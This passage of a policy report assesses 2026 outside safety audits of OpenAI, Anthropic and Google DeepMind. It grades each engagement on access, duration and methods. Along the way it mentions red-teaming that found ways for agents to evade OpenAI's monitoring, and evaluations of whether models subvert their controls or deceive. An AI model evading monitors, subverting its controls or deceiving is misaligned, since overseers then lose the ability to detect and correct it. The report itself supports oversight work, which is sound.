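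OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers couldn't tell whether the missing material was trivial.

The findings also aged quickly. They describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. News of the findings came out on 22 October, 93 days later. By then OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. A live certificate would have marked the old findings as out of date and the new system as unresolved.

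### OpenAI's account of deep access

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company named four areas of work for them and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in security testing, where an early report could help attackers. But the published report then describes a system that has already changed, so assessors also need time to retest the fixes.

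OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers have, including saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. The announcement also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

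The four agreements differ a great deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They want to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. The work follows a design from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. In this pilot there are four:

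- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

It would make sense to test the fourth claim first, because the evidence for the second and third partly depends on it. If OpenAI's monitors would detect only half of all attempts, two independent attempts would both go undetected a quarter of the time, and the company could honestly report that it had seen none. Mowshowitz quotes a plan for two reports, the second of which would cover detectability, evaluations and internal use.

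METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its output). Within that run, METR chooses its own priorities and can test saved versions of the model and read records from training and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

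Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff for the pilot.

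Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such research is valuable, but work done mainly for the developer's benefit isn't an audit in the sense used here.

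### The critics' account of narrow access

OpenAI's critics mostly accept that the assessors are good and that the material they will see is valuable, but object that it covers only a small part of the company. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing." None of the four can read the company's internal messages on Slack.

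Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before continuing the discussion, so an employee could not discuss a problem with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

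Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from these conversations. For example, if an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently, such as from logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

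Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He adds that the dismissals may discourage others from speaking, whether or not they were justified. Korbak now calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all.

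The assessors' statements support part of what these former employees say, though the former employees have an obvious grievance. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and 48 days later it announced a pilot with much narrower terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable.

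Relations may have worsened since. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, dated 4 December, Apollo's head of research says that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may not be able to reach a definite conclusion on most of its four claims. The article is brief, so it is best read with some caution until Apollo publishes its own reports.

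OpenAI's description of deep access and the critics' description of narrow access are largely compatible. Evaluators who can read a model's unedited reasoning and test versions of it saved during training have better model access than most outside testers had in 2025, but they still can't check whether the rest of the company follows its policies. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

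The publishing terms have improved since the summer. In the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions. Transluce can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. These terms are close to what the AI Evaluator Forum called for in its open letter, where it asked that evaluators have full editorial control and be open about their access and the terms of their work.

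Transluce still can't publish results about models that only OpenAI staff use, which is a severe restriction. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive those results and the unredacted report. The committee could therefore have good evidence about an unreleased model while the public had none. If an assurance level describes how confident a sceptical outsider can be, the same work would deserve a lower level based on what is published than on what the committee receives.

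The published terms include no general rule for retesting when OpenAI releases a new model. The agreements tie findings to named models, periods or training runs, so readers should at least be able to tell what the findings cover. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead, and a series of short pilots would leave gaps.

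### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did. Of the outside work at Anthropic so far, METR's 11-week examination of the pace of research is best suited to comparison with the AAL table. METR had data on unreleased models, which put its access well above what AAL-1 requires, but its scope was narrow because it examined one claim rather than the company's safety controls in general. As with Transluce's pilot, the published report may deserve a lower grade than the unredacted version.

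The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case put in roughly 78 days of work between them, over four times the 18 that the Hugging Face investigators spent on site. But they worked from a published argument and didn't run their own tests on the model. They could show that the argument had gaps, which other outsiders can check, but not whether Gemini was capable of scheming.

### Grading the engagements

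The table below applies the AAL descriptions to each engagement. "Partly" means the work has some but not all features of that level. The last column uses the strict rule from the section on the AALs, in which the weakest dimension sets the grade. The grades for OpenAI's November programme are based on the announced terms, because the assessors haven't yet published their results.

| Engagement | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Methods | Strict grade |
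|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and others on the Hugging Face attack | Below AAL-1: six days on site | Partly AAL-2: records of internal agents | Unclear | Partly AAL-1: review of records, much of it by AI | Below AAL-1 |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | AAL-1: three weeks | Partly AAL-2: internal code | AAL-1: documents and some staff | Partly AAL-2: determined attacks on one control | AAL-1 |
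| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case | AAL-1: three months, part-time | Below AAL-1: published argument | Below AAL-1: little contact | Partly AAL-1: document review | Below AAL-1 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | AAL-2: four months | Partly AAL-2: code, training data and saved versions | AAL-1: approved staff | Partly AAL-2: tests of four claims | AAL-1 |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Partly AAL-2: one training run | Unclear | Partly AAL-2: its own searches and elicitation | Too little information |
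| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1: six weeks | Partly AAL-2: unedited reasoning and transcripts | AAL-1: selected documents | Partly AAL-2: review of internal evaluations | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Partly AAL-3: model internals | Unclear | Partly AAL-3: research into internals | Too little information |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | AAL-1: 11 weeks | Partly AAL-2: data on unreleased models | Unclear | Unclear | AAL-1 at most |

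Some of these grades are debatable. Eleven weeks is close to the "months" that AAL-2 requires, and a generous reader might accept it. The strict rule also seems harsh for the monitoring exercise, in which two people with access to the code found serious flaws in three weeks. On the narrow question of whether agents could evade that monitor, their work probably provided stronger evidence than most AAL-1 audits would.

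The grade is fairer for conclusions about OpenAI as a company. The four November agreements together cover training, monitoring, model internals and internal tests, but they do not amount to an AAL-2 audit. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that auditors reproduced a company's capability evaluations and that the company followed its release gate. The closest any of the agreements comes to examining that gate is Transluce's planned follow-up in 2027, which should include information on how test results inform release decisions.

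For AAL-2, the AAL table calls for audits by accredited organisations, but no widely recognised body yet accredits auditors of frontier AI. Read literally, that requirement would have kept every engagement in 2026 below AAL-2, however much access the developer gave.

### The forecast for AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues forecast in January that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026. If "ready" means that somebody had completed such an audit of a frontier developer, none of the engagements above met the forecast, even by December. Brundage and colleagues may have meant only that auditors could do the work if a developer allowed it, and the evidence on whether they could is mixed.

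Apollo's pilot suggests that willingness is a large part of the problem. An evaluation organisation found six people for four months, roughly 500 working days, and OpenAI had systems to give them secure access to code and training data. Letting them read Slack or interview people across the company would raise security and privacy concerns, but wouldn't require new technology. OpenAI chose not to include either in the first phase.

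The Hugging Face investigation suggests a shortage of methods as well. The researchers had relevant records but couldn't read them all or fully trust the AI agents that helped. More days on site would have let them read more, but wouldn't have resolved their doubts about the agents. Records like these will probably grow as developers run more agents at once.

An AAL-2 audit in 2027 is still plausible, particularly if OpenAI and Transluce agree on the broader assessment they have planned and a developer opens its release decisions to the same kind of scrutiny. AAL-3 looks much less likely by early 2027, the earliest date forecast for it. It would require auditors to have access to every system and relevant person in a company, and in December 2026 OpenAI's assessors still needed approval to talk to an engineer.
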